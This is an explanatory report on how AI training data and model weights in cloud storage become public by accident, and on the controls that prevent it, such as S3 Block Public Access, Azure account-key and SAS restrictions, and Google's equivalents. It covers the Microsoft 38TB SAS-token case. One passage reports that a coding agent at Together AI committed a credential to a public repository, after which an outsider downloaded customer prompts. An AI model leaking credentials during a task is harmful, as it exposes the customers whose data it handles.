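# Preventive controls against accidental public exposure of AI training data and models

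## How stored data becomes public by accident

Companies that develop AI systems keep their training data, models and researchers' working files in cloud storage, on disks that are owned by Amazon, Microsoft, Google or a smaller provider and that staff reach over the internet. The models are stored as files of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run them. Preventive controls against accidental exposure are the settings, software and account arrangements that keep an employee's mistake from making such files public. These mistakes are mundane, such as changing a permission to get a download working or posting a link without knowing how much it opens. They can expose files without any action by an attacker, though an attacker may find the files afterwards.

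### Files, buckets and the people in charge of them

Large collections of files are usually kept in object storage, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) S3, Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage or Google Cloud Storage. An object is a file together with some metadata, such as the date it was last changed. A bucket, which Azure calls a container, is a named collection of objects. According to AWS's *What is Amazon S3?*, every object has its own web address, which combines the name of the bucket with the name of the object. This feature matters most for accidents because anyone can send a request to the address, and only a permission check prevents them from getting a training set stored in S3.

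New S3 buckets are private by default, and AWS also turns on a setting called Block Public Access for each one. Azure likewise refuses anonymous requests, which carry no proof of who is asking, unless someone allows them. Accidental exposure on these services therefore requires someone to change the default access settings, so it matters who has permission to do that.

Azure groups containers into storage accounts, an extra layer of organization. One storage account can hold any number of containers and, by default, up to 5 pebibytes of data (about 5,600 terabytes), according to Microsoft's *Storage account overview*. Each has two account keys, long secret codes that give full access to everything inside. A storage account is different from a cloud account, which is the administrative unit that owns the storage, meaning an AWS account, an Azure subscription or a Google Cloud project. A cloud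 account is also different from a personal login, since one AWS account typically contains many users. AWS recommends that customers have several accounts, partly to isolate each account's resources from the others'.

Cloud accounts belong to an organization, which normally corresponds to the company. Its administrators can sort the accounts into groups (organizational units on AWS, folders on Google) and attach rules to the whole organization or to any group, and the rules apply to everything underneath. The administrators of a single cloud account cannot loosen these organization policies. On AWS, however, the policies that limit users' permissions do not apply to the management account, which the company uses to run the organization, so AWS advises customers to keep their data out of it.

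Control over storage can spread quickly below the organization level. According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, the person who creates a project becomes its owner, and a new organization by default lets everyone in the company's domain create projects. Unless the company changes that default, a researcher can create a project and control its buckets the same day. On S3, only a bucket's owner can attach a bucket policy, which specifies who may read or write the contents.

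Azure splits the authority more finely. Someone with write permission on a container can open it to anonymous readers only if the storage account allows anonymous access, and changing that setting takes a role that can manage storage accounts. Reading the account keys takes a separate permission. Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* says this permission comes with the common Owner and Contributor roles, while Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure storage keys* (2023) lists the default holders as the creator of the storage account and any owners who inherit rights over it. A person who cannot lift a storage account's ban on anonymous access may therefore still be able to read its keys, and with a key can sign a link that opens everything in the account to anyone who has the link.

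### Public permissions and signed links

Private data becomes public in four ways: a public permission on a bucket, a signed link that grants too much access, a leaked key or password, or a private file copied to a public location.

The simplest of these is a public permission. Research groups regularly publish models and datasets, so they have good reasons to make some buckets public. Accidents happen when they open the wrong bucket or leave private files in a public one. On Azure, a container is public only if both the storage account and the container are set to allow anonymous access, according to Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*. A container has two possible levels of public access. At the lower level, anyone who knows a file's address can read it. At the higher level, anyone can also list every file in the container, so they don't need to know the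 addresses beforehand.

Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (October 2026) reported that Cybernews, a security news site, had found a single open storage bucket belonging to the AI service 302.ai that held 17.6 million files. They included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information. Nobody has confirmed malicious access, but that doesn't prove that nobody accessed the files.

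A signed link is a web address with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone who has it access data without logging in, while the bucket itself stays private. AWS calls it a presigned URL, Google calls it a signed URL, and Azure calls it a shared access signature, or SAS token. The person who creates an Azure link chooses what it opens (a single file, a container or a whole storage account), what the holder may do there, and when it expires. Used carefully, a signed link is a sensible way to share one file with one outside colleague.

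The standard example of careless SAS token use comes from Microsoft's own AI researchers. Their GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, offered code and models for image recognition. Its instructions gave an Azure address for downloading the models, and that address contained a SAS token. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the repository in 2023 while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* gives the fullest account of what they found.

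The token gave access to the entire storage account, which held the models and 38 terabytes of other data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages from 359 employees. The token also granted full control when read access would have been enough, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten the files. Overwriting was the greater danger because the models were stored in pickle, a Python format that can include code that runs when someone loads the file. Anyone who downloaded a tampered model would have got it from a repository under Microsoft's name.

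The storage account was private, so an administrator who inspected it would have seen nothing wrong. Azure also had no record of the token, because users sign these tokens on their own computers.

Someone committed the link to a public GitHub repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. When the link expired, the downloads presumably stopped working, and the next day someone fixed this by extending the expiry by thirty years, to 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked it on 24 June. A replacement went up on GitHub on 7 July, Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August, and the case became public on 18 September. The exposure window, the time from when outsiders could first reach the data until someone closed off access, was just under three years, of which Microsoft's response took two days.

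Microsoft (2023) gave a milder but not contradictory account. It said the exposed material consisted of backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. It also said that no customer data was exposed and no other internal service was at risk. It attributed the exposure to an overly permissive token, not a flaw in Azure Storage, and disclosed that its own scanner had found the link but the alert was marked as a false positive. A spokesperson repeated that no customer data was exposed in The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*.

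There is no obvious reason to doubt that assurance, but it covers only whose data was exposed, not whether anyone other than Wiz opened the link. Wiz researcher Shir Tamari said in TechTarget that "practically anyone" could have discovered and exploited it. However, neither company said when the backups were added to the storage account, so the private files may have been accessible for much less than three years.

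### Leaked keys and misplaced files

The most permissive SAS token gives about as much access as the account key that signed it, and sometimes the key itself leaks. A program that reads from storage needs a credential (a key, password or access token). Some developers take the shortcut of writing the credential into the code, then expose it when they publish the code online.

AI agents can now expose data by accident too. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) relays a disclosure that Together AI, a company that runs AI models for paying customers, made on 21 November 2026. One of its coding agents, an AI program that writes and changes software, had committed a credential to a public GitHub repository. The credential gave access to a private store on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where Together AI kept samples of customers'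 prompts for testing. This accident made theft easy, and an outsider downloaded the samples before the company reversed the commit.

Leaked credentials also turn up inside training data. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reported on a search of all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets. It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Some gave access to cloud storage buckets. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information covering, by Ayrey's estimate, 3.7% of the world's population. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells scanning software and has an interest in reporting large numbers. The total also includes every type of credential, such as database keys and tokens for publishing software, so it doesn't show how many buckets were open. Still, the search checked that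 the credentials worked, which is much better evidence than finding text that only looks like a credential.

The remaining route is putting a private file in a place that is meant to be public, which can happen without a faulty permission or a stray key. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a version of its programming tool Claude Code on npm, a platform where developers download software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the release exposed about 500,000 lines of internal source code in roughly 1,900 files, apparently because Anthropic had uploaded the original code along with the finished program. The release contained no model weights. Anthropic called it a packaging issue due to human error. Roy Paz, an outside security researcher, thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards,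 which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the leak is more worrying for anyone designing controls, because it happened with the safeguards in place. An early version of the same tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

Days before the npm release, Anthropic also accidentally exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files in the system that held its website's content. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the files included a draft about a model the company had not yet announced, and that anyone with some technical knowledge could request them from the system without a login. Unlike S3 and Azure, where files stay private by default until someone acts to expose them, this system made every upload public unless an employee marked it private, so an employee could expose a file by forgetting to do so.

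### Preventing, detecting and limiting

Controls against these accidents can prevent, detect or limit an exposure. Preventive controls keep data from ever becoming reachable, for example by blocking a permission change or an upload. Detective controls find exposures that have already begun, and shorten them if someone acts on the alert. Limiting controls reduce how much a stranger can reach, what the stranger can do there, or how long the access lasts. The first expiry date on the Microsoft link was a limiting control, but people undid it. A scanner also detected the link, but its alert didn't lead to a fix.

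Five controls are in common use. An organization-wide public access block rejects anonymous requests even when a bucket's own permissions would allow them. A company can refuse signed links altogether or limit their scope and lifetime. Secret scanning automatically searches code, files or datasets for credentials. Posture management software repeatedly checks cloud settings against a list of rules and reports or repairs violations. Publishing accounts are separate cloud or storage accounts that hold only what is meant for the public. The table shows how each control affects each route, with a dash where it has no effect.

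| Control | Public permission | Signed link that grants too much | Leaked key or password | Private file in a public place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide public access block | Prevents | – | – | – |
| Refusing or limiting signed links | – | Refusal prevents; narrow scope and short life limit | Refusing Azure account keys makes a leaked one useless | – |
| Secret scanning | – | Prevents before upload, detects after | Prevents before upload, detects after | Helps only if the file contains a credential |
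| Posture management | Detects, sometimes repairs | Detects storage that permits such links, not the links themselves | Detects storage that accepts account keys, not the leak | – |
| Publishing account | Limits | Limits | Limits | – |

The first row has dashes because a public access block rejects anonymous requests, and a request with a valid signature or key is not anonymous. The entries for publishing accounts apply only to mistakes made inside the publishing account, where even a link to everything exposes no private data. A separate publishing account does not reduce the damage from an overbroad link to a research account.

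The last column is nearly empty because a public location has to accept files and serve them to strangers, and a storage system cannot detect that a particular file was meant to stay private. In Azure, for example, the container that holds a static website stays public even when its storage account disallows anonymous access. Any control that stops a misplaced file has to act before the file arrives, either in the release process or through the judgment of the person copying it.

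## Organization-wide blocks on public storage

Mistakenly granting public permissions is the easiest of these accidents to prevent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer a public access block that a company can enforce across all its cloud accounts. Amazon's version, S3 Block Public Access, is the most complicated. S3 access rules can contain many statements with many conditions, so it is often hard to tell whether they allow public access.

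### The four settings on Amazon S3

Employees can make S3 data public with an access control list (ACL), which is a short list of grants on a bucket or a single object, or with a bucket policy, whose statements allow or deny certain actions to certain people, sometimes under conditions. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes four settings for blocking public access, two for ACLs and two for policies. In each pair, one setting rejects new public permissions and the other cancels the effect of existing ones.

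| Setting | What S3 does when it is on | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| BlockPublicAcls | Rejects uploads and permission changes that carry a public ACL | ACLs that already exist |
| IgnorePublicAcls | Disregards every public ACL on the bucket and its objects | New public ACLs, which people can still attach but which have no effect |
| BlockPublicPolicy | Rejects a new bucket policy that allows public access | Policies already in place |
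| RestrictPublicBuckets | Limits a bucket with a public policy to AWS's own services and authorized users in the owner's account | Buckets whose policy is not public |

An ACL counts as public if it grants any permission to either of two predefined groups, AllUsers and AuthenticatedUsers. Despite its name, AuthenticatedUsers includes anyone with an AWS account, not just the company's own logged-in staff. ACLs now matter mainly on older buckets, because AWS has disabled them by default on new ones since April 2023.

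AWS recommends turning on all four settings. If an administrator turns on only the two that reject new public permissions, buckets that are already public stay public. The other two block public access, but on their own they still let employees add public permissions that will take effect if anyone lifts the block.

The settings can be applied to a whole organization, a cloud account, a bucket or an access point (a named endpoint for reaching a bucket, with its own policy), but not to individual objects. When the levels disagree, S3 applies the most restrictive combination. For example, if the organization's policy turns the block on, a bucket stays blocked even if a researcher turns the block off for that bucket. A bucket with its own block also stays blocked when the organization has none.

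A block set only on a bucket is weak. Anyone who can edit the bucket's policy can use it to give themselves permission to change the block settings, then turn the block off and publish the contents. AWS therefore advises setting BlockPublicPolicy for the whole account, where it keeps rejecting public policies even if the bucket's own settings change. But an account's administrators can remove the account-level block too, since AWS uses a single permission for turning it on and deleting it.

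### Enforcing the block from above

Until late 2025, companies had to set the block account by account. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (26 November 2025) announced a single policy that administrators can attach to the whole organization, an organizational unit or chosen accounts. While the policy is active, nobody can change the block settings at the account level. New accounts inherit the policy from their place in the organization, so a research team's new account has the block from the day it opens, without anyone having to set it.

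According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, the organization-level policy turns all four settings on or off together. A company therefore can't use it to reject only new public policies while finding out which old ones its applications rely on. It has to configure that setting account by account, or exclude accounts with public buckets from the organization-level policy. This is one reason to keep data meant for the public in separate accounts.

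AWS keeps each account's earlier settings and restores them when the policy no longer applies, so removing the policy leaves an account that never had its own block without one. The same presumably happens when someone moves such an account into an organizational unit that the policy does not cover.

### What counts as public

These blocks depend on S3 being able to distinguish public policies from private ones. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (2024), by D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues at AWS, describes three requirements for the definition of "public". It had to match what customers mean by the word, be precise enough for software to check, and require no customer input, so that one click could turn the block on.

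Because of the third demand, AWS has to work out whom a company trusts from the bucket policy, without asking the company. S3 treats every bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values of certain kinds, such as a particular AWS account, organization, user or role, a particular private network inside AWS, or a range of internet addresses. A policy that admits requests from the network "vpc-91237329" is therefore private. Values containing wildcards don't count as fixed, so a policy that admits requests from "vpc-*" is public, since anybody can create a network whose name begins that way.

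The number of people who can access a bucket has little bearing on whether S3 treats it as public. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* gives the example of a policy that opens a bucket to everyone in one organization, which could mean hundreds of thousands of users and roles in thousands of accounts. S3 treats that bucket as private because a single customer controls who belongs to the organization.

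The same article contrasts this with a policy that looks much stricter. The caller must have the username Alice, carry a "finance" department tag, belong to any AWS organization, log in with two factors, use an encrypted connection and come from the address 10.20.30.40 within a private network. S3 classes this policy as public because a stranger can meet every condition. They can open an AWS account, create a user named Alice with the tag, set up an organization and a private network, assign that address to a machine, and use it to access the storage.

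A deny statement can also make a policy private. One of AWS's examples allows everyone to read a bucket and then denies all access to anyone outside one organization. The first statement alone would make the bucket public, but together the two statements let only the organization's members read it.

S3 needed a special rule for internet addresses. A large company may own millions of them, so a policy that allows a large range is not necessarily public, but a policy could also list enough ranges to cover the whole internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the limit at the size of a "/8" block, which is 2²⁴ (16,777,216) addresses. According to D'Antoni and colleagues, this is the largest block that a single entity owns. S3 treats any policy that allows more addresses than that as public. For the newer IPv6 addresses, the limit is a "/32" block.

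If a policy grants the public an action that S3 does not support, Block Public Access still treats the policy as public, because AWS might add that action later.

The definition still lets some serious mistakes through. If a researcher mistypes a partner's account number, the policy passes because it names a fixed account, even though that account belongs to a stranger. A policy that admits a range of 16 million addresses also passes, whether the range belongs to the company or to an internet provider's customers. Block Public Access was built to stop a bucket from being open to everyone, not to check that the right people have access, which it could not do without information from the customer.

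### One public statement can shut out a partner

S3 classifies a bucket policy as a whole, which can have an odd side effect. AWS gives the example of a bucket owned by Account-1 whose policy has three statements. The first gives access to CloudTrail, AWS's service for recording activity, the second to another company's account, Account-2, and the third to everyone, with no conditions.

The third statement makes the whole policy public. If RestrictPublicBuckets is on, S3 then admits only AWS's own services and authorized users in the owner's account. CloudTrail keeps its access, but S3 blocks both the public and Account-2, even though a statement grants Account-2 access by name. Deleting the public statement makes the policy private again and restores Account-2's access while RestrictPublicBuckets stays on.

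In an account with all four settings on, a new mistake can't cause this, because BlockPublicPolicy would reject the third statement when someone tried to save it. It happens when a company turns on the block over existing policies. If an AI developer shares a dataset with a university through an old, carelessly written policy, the university's downloads could stop on the day the block takes effect. That is a nuisance, though it reveals a public statement that somebody should have removed long ago. The danger is that an engineer in a hurry will restore the downloads by turning off the block.

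### Proving that a policy is private

AWS translates a policy into logic and uses software to prove that no stranger could get in. Checking a policy against the definition by eye is unreliable, and simple searches are not much better. A search for wildcards would flag the harmless policy that allows everyone and then denies outsiders, and a search that excused any policy with conditions would pass the one about Alice. Software also cannot try every possible request, because there are too many.

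The translation comes from Zelkova, an AWS tool that Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe with the example of a university course. A bucket holds an exam and its answers in a folder named cs240. Its policy allows everyone to read everything in the folder and denies students the answer file. Zelkova describes any request with three variables: p for the person, a for the action and r for the file. The allow statement becomes

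Y₀: a = getObject, and r matches cs240/*

and the deny statement becomes

Y₁: a = getObject, and p = students, and r = cs240/Answer.pdf.

S3 grants a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, so the policy as a whole is "Y₀ and not Y₁". If a stranger asks for the answer file, Y₀ is true because the file is in the folder, and Y₁ is false because the stranger is not a student. S3 therefore grants the request. Whoever wrote the policy considered only students and overlooked everyone else who could request the file.

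Zelkova finds such cases automatically by passing the formula to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. In AWS's example, a solver checking whether x + y is always greater than x − y quickly finds the counterexample x = 5, y = −1. For a bucket policy, the counterexample is a request from a stranger that S3 would grant.

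In *Block Public Access*, Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) turned this method into a control that S3 could run constantly. They call a policy "trust safe" if it grants access only to trusted parties. Their tool builds a formula that is true for exactly the requests that would break this rule. If the solver proves that no request can satisfy the formula, the policy is trust safe. The proof covers every possible request, including ones a tester might not think to try.

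This analysis can be slow. Backes and colleagues showed that wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In the worst case, the time needed is thought to grow very quickly with the length of the policy. Real policies are mostly much easier, and Zelkova took under 160 milliseconds on 99% of queries. But S3 receives millions of requests a second, and even a tenth of a second for each would be far too slow.

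Bouchet and colleagues got around this by having the tool remove the parts of the policy that concern only trusted parties before it runs the solver. The remaining part, called the residual policy, covers only access by untrusted parties and is usually much smaller. Often its form alone is enough to show whether the policy is public, so the solver never has to run. In AWS's three-statement example, the tool would remove the statements about CloudTrail and Account-2, leaving one that plainly admits everyone. If the policy had only those two statements, nothing would be left, so the policy would be private.

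Counting internet addresses made the problem harder again, since solvers are good at finding one example and poor at counting millions. D’Antoni and colleagues solved it by sorting addresses into classes that the policy treats alike. One of their examples has four statements:

- anyone in one named AWS account may use the bucket from a certain range of addresses
- a user named Alice may use it from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses beginning with 14 or 15
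- a user named Bob may use it from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers those beginning with 20 or 21
- nobody may use it from addresses beginning with 14

The first statement can be ignored because the account is trusted. The names Alice and Bob don't restrict access, since anyone can create a user with either name. The remaining addresses fall into three classes. The last statement denies those beginning with 14. Those beginning with 15 add 16,777,216 to the count, and those beginning with 20 or 21 add 33,554,432. The total of 50,331,648 is three times the limit, so the policy is public. The solver needs to test only one address from each class, and the software adds up the sizes of the classes that are allowed access. In a trial on 700,000 policies containing internet addresses, the method gave an answer within three seconds for all but about seven (99.999%).

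These are strong results, but they come from AWS employees testing AWS's own tool, and the timings show only that the check is fast. A proof that a policy is "private" is also only as useful as the definition of "private" it relies on. The researcher who mistyped the account number would get a correct proof that the bucket is closed to the public, even though the policy gives the wrong account access.

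### Google's and Azure's versions

Google calls its version public access prevention, and Azure's version is the storage account setting for anonymous access. Neither needs a solver, because both providers define public access more simply than AWS does.

| | Amazon S3 | Google Cloud Storage | Azure Blob Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the block refuses | Access through any ACL or policy that S3 classes as public | Access through grants to two groups, allUsers and allAuthenticatedUsers | Requests that carry no credentials |
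| Where administrators can enforce it | Organization, organizational unit, account, bucket, access point | Organization, folder, project, bucket | Storage account, or many at once through Azure Policy |
| When levels disagree | The strictest wins | A block on the bucket itself always holds; otherwise the nearest level above decides | The storage account overrides the container |
| New storage | Blocked since April 2023 | Blocked only if someone turns it on | Blocked since November 2023, unless the subscription has opted out |

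Once the block is on in Google Cloud, requests that rely on either group fail, and so do attempts to add the groups to a bucket's permissions. The organization-level rule applies to both existing and new buckets. Administrators can make the rule depend on tags, the labels that a company attaches to its buckets, which allows finer exceptions than AWS's organization-level policy.

Google handles exceptions differently from AWS. A bucket can enforce the block itself or inherit the setting from its project, from the folder if the project has none, or from the organization if neither does. A project with the rule turned off is therefore exempt even if the organization has turned it on. Google Cloud recommends this as the way to allow a public website in an otherwise closed organization. This is practical, but an administrator who sees the rule turned on for the organization cannot conclude that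 every project has it. Projects that belong to no organization, such as one a researcher set up with a personal login, cannot have the rule and depend on each bucket's setting.

According to Google's documentation, Cloud Audit Logs, Google's standard record of activity, does not track access to public objects. A company that finds an open bucket may therefore have no record of who read it, unless it had already set up separate usage logs. Blocking public access can take up to 10 minutes to take effect, and copies of public files can stay in internet caches for longer, an hour under Google's default setting.

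Microsoft introduced Azure's setting for disallowing public access across a storage account in July 2020, the same month the link to its own AI storage was posted on GitHub (*Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts*, 2020). New accounts still let users make containers public unless someone disallowed it. According to Chakraborti's *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* (2023), Microsoft began disallowing anonymous access by default in September 2023 for new accounts created through Azure's website and in November for those created by other means.

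The change did not affect existing storage accounts. Customers could also opt out by registering a whole subscription, after which new storage accounts in it allow anonymous access as before. The opt-out is easy to forget, and a team that registered in 2023 to keep one application running may still be creating storage accounts that can be opened to the public.

A company needs Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for applying rules to many subscriptions at once, to stop the people who manage storage accounts from switching the public access setting back. Microsoft's *Azure Policy built-in definitions for Azure Storage* lists one rule that can either report or refuse storage accounts that allow public access, and another that changes the setting. Refusal works only when someone creates or alters an account, so the company has to find and fix old accounts that nobody has altered separately.

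### What still gets through

A public access block does not stop access through signed links or leaked keys. Google Cloud states that its block does not affect signed URLs. When a request includes credentials, Azure checks them and ignores the anonymous access setting, so even the strictest block would not have prevented Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure.

Files can also become public despite the block through a content delivery network, a group of servers that keeps copies of files close to the people who download them. AWS recommends that customers who host a website on S3 put its CloudFront network in front of the bucket and keep the block on. CloudFront then fetches the files under its own identity and serves them to the public. Google's private bucket access works in much the same way, and Google's block does not prevent it. This is good practice for a real website, since the public can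 reach only what the network serves. But if an engineer connects the network to the wrong bucket, the files in it can become public while every setting on the bucket still shows that public access is blocked.

Block Public Access examines the rules on S3 buckets, objects and access points, but permissions set elsewhere can also grant access. AWS tells customers to separately check the permissions attached to users and roles, and those on the data's encryption keys. A role that outsiders can assume could read a blocked bucket even if the bucket's policy contains no public statement. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues later built a tool at AWS to analyze several types of policy together, because policies can interact in ways that a check of one policy misses.

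The blocks also don't protect databases, because they apply only to the object storage service. A database accepts connections at its own address and checks its own passwords. If a team starts a database on a rented machine and leaves it open to the internet without a password, S3 Block Public Access can't stop outsiders from connecting. The blocks don't cover other companies' platforms either, such as npm or the website system that exposed Anthropic's drafts.

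### Old permissions can come back

The blocks override public permissions but do not delete them. If someone removes a block, a bucket with a public policy or ACL becomes public again on both S3 and Google Cloud. Azure's storage account setting also overrides container settings, so a container still set to public would presumably become public again too.

Lifting a block can expose data that was never public before. Suppose a team made a bucket public in 2019 to share a small dataset. The company later turned on a block, and people began to keep model weights in the bucket because it seemed private. If an administrator then lifts the block for an unrelated reason, the old permission applies to everything in the bucket, including the weights. Google Cloud warns that a file created while the block was on can become public if its bucket is, even if the file has no public permission of its own.

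When IgnorePublicAcls is on, S3 returns the permissions it is currently enforcing when someone requests a bucket's ACL, not the stored ACL. A bucket could therefore look private to an administrator who checks its ACL before removing the block, then become public once the block is removed.

The best remedy is to delete the old permissions while the block is on, which is also the safest time to do it. It also helps to set a block on each bucket in addition to the one at the account or organization level, because the bucket's own block stays in force if the higher-level one is removed. S3 buckets created since April 2023 have a bucket-level block by default, unless someone has removed it. The buckets most at risk are older ones that depend entirely on a block at the account or organization level.

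### How much storage the blocks cover

AWS, Google and Microsoft do not say in their documentation how many buckets or cloud accounts have a block in force. The figures AWS staff have given measure activity. Bouchet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their tool analyzed millions of policies every day, and the abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, gives a figure of over a billion solver queries a day for the wider system. These figures show that the check is heavily used but do not measure coverage, because one bucket can lead to many queries and Zelkova also serves AWS products unrelated to storage.

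The defaults give a rough idea of which storage is unprotected. On S3 and Azure, storage created since 2023 should be closed unless someone chose to open it, so most of the unprotected storage there is probably old. On Google Cloud, unprotected storage can be of any age, because public access prevention applies only where somebody has turned it on. Old storage is also the hardest to close. Both AWS and Google warn that the block will break any application that depends on public access, and they advise customers to look for such applications first. In a company with thousands of buckets, some created by people who have since left, that search can take so long that the company puts off the block indefinitely.

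A company can measure how much of its storage its public-access blocks cover. AWS CloudTrail records where the organization-level policy is attached and whether it is in force in each account, Google's Cloud Asset Inventory can show the permissions of every bucket in an organization, and Azure Policy can report storage accounts that still allow anonymous access.

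## Refusing account keys and signed links

Public access blocks let signed requests through, so a company that wants to close that route has to refuse signed links or the keys that sign them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a way to do this. This works even on links the company doesn't know about, but it also breaks some everyday tools that use links or account keys internally.

### How a link gets its signature

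A signed link consists of the web address of the stored data, followed by the signer's settings and the signature. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* gives an example in which the signature covers ten fields.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | blobsamples | The storage account |
| Permissions | rwlc | Read, write, list and create |
| Services | b | Blob Storage, but not Azure's file, queue or table storage |
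| Resource types | sco | The service as a whole, its containers and the objects in them |
| Start | 24 May 2023, 01:51:36 | When the link begins to work |
| Expiry | 24 May 2023, 09:51:36 | When it stops, eight hours later |
| Internet address | (empty) | Requests may come from anywhere |
| Protocol | https | Encrypted connections only |
| Version | 2022-11-02 | Which version of the storage service's rules applies |
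| Encryption scope | (empty) | No special encryption for uploads |

The signer's software writes these values one per line, in this order, to form a text called the string-to-sign. It then calculates the signature from that text and the account key:

signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, string-to-sign))

SHA-256 is a hash function. It turns any input into a 256-bit value, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different value. HMAC is a standard method for mixing a secret key into a hash:

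HMAC-SHA256(K, m) = SHA256((K ⊕ opad) ‖ SHA256((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here m is the text and K is the key, padded with zeros to 64 bytes if it is shorter. The values ipad and opad are fixed 64-byte patterns, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Base64 encodes the result as 44 printable characters. In Microsoft's *Service SAS examples*, the signature of a link for reading a container named "pictures" for one day in August 2013 begins with "a39+YozJ".

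When someone uses the link, Azure recalculates the signature from the settings in the web address and its own copy of the account key. If the result matches the signature in the link and the settings allow the request, Azure serves the file. Editing the expiry date in the link changes the string-to-sign, so the signature no longer matches, and nobody can calculate a new one without the key. A match proves that the signer had the account key but not who the signer was.

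This type of link has no field for a container or file name, so it gives access to every container in the storage account. The signer can restrict only the services, permissions, times and IP addresses. According to Wiz, Microsoft's AI researchers used this type of link for their model downloads. To share only the models, they would have needed a different type of link or a separate storage account.

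Amazon's links have a narrower scope. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) explains that each one permits a single operation, such as downloading one file. The signer creates the link with their own AWS credentials, and S3 checks the signer's permissions each time someone uses it, so the link fails if the signer has lost access to the file.

### Why a company can't forbid signing

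Anyone with the key can sign a link on a laptop with no internet connection. AWS says it can't limit the creation of presigned URLs because signing is a calculation that follows a published standard. With Azure, signing also happens on the user's computer, even when an employee makes the link on Azure's website. Wiz found that the browser downloads the account key and signs the link itself. An employee who saves the key can sign any number of links later.

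A company can therefore intervene only by keeping people from getting a working key or by making the storage service reject the request when someone uses the link. Rejecting the request is more reliable because it also stops links that someone signed years ago and posted somewhere the company has never searched.

### Azure's three types of link

Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* describes three types of SAS token in Azure, and the key that signs a token determines which controls can stop it. An account SAS, the type in the table above, can cover several storage services at once. A service SAS covers a resource in just one service, such as a container or a file in Blob Storage. The account key signs both of these types. A user delegation SAS instead depends on the login of the person or program that creates it.

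| Type | Signed with | If Azure refuses account keys | If the company blocks key listing and rotates the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | Stops working | Old links stop working, and new ones require a copy of the new key |
| Service SAS | Account key | Stops working | Old links stop working, and new ones require a copy of the new key |
| User delegation SAS | Temporary key tied to a login | Keeps working | Keeps working |

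Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes how the third type works. The signer logs in through Microsoft Entra ID, the service that handles employees' logins to Azure, and then requests a user delegation key from Azure Storage, which lasts at most seven days. The signer uses this key to sign links with the same HMAC calculation, but the signed fields also include the signer's identity. Azure can refuse to issue the key to someone without the right role. Once it has issued the key, however, the signer can make any number of links, and Azure has no record of a link until someone uses it.

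A user delegation SAS grants only the permissions that both the link and its signer have. If a researcher who can only read a container signs a link that allows writing, the link still allows only reading. The link also cannot open more than one container or last more than a week. If Microsoft's researchers had made the same mistake with this type of link, a stranger could have reached far less, although the one exposed container might still have held private files.

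Some of Microsoft's documentation still describes user delegation SAS as limited to Blob Storage, but Microsoft has since extended it to files, queues and tables. In February 2026 it also began a public preview of a stricter version, according to *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026). The signer names one person or program in the link, and that user has to log in before the link works, so a stranger who finds the link on GitHub can't use it. This version can't be used for public downloads because the signer needs the recipient's identity in advance.

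### Refusing account keys on Azure

Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* describes the AllowSharedKeyAccess setting. When an administrator sets it to false, the storage account rejects every request that uses an account key, including a leaked one, or a link signed with an account key.

New storage accounts lack this protection because the setting starts out empty, and Azure treats an empty value as permission to use account keys. The setting is separate from the one for anonymous access, so an account that refuses account keys can still serve files to anonymous readers if someone has allowed that.

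The setting became generally available on 7 May 2021, according to Microsoft (2021). Five months later, someone renewed the link to the AI researchers' storage account until 2051. If the account had refused account keys by then, the renewed link would not have worked.

Anyone who can manage a storage account can turn account keys back on, so a company needs Azure Policy to enforce this setting too. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* describes a built-in rule with two modes. In audit mode, it lists the storage accounts that still accept account keys and changes nothing. In deny mode, it stops people from creating such accounts or turning account keys back on. As with anonymous access, administrators must fix existing storage accounts separately, by hand or with a repair task.

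Another method, suggested by Wiz, is to block the operation that lists a storage account's keys and then replace the keys. Nobody can then fetch a key to sign new links, and the old links fail because Azure no longer has the keys that signed them. If the company replaces only one of the account's two keys, links signed with the other will keep working.

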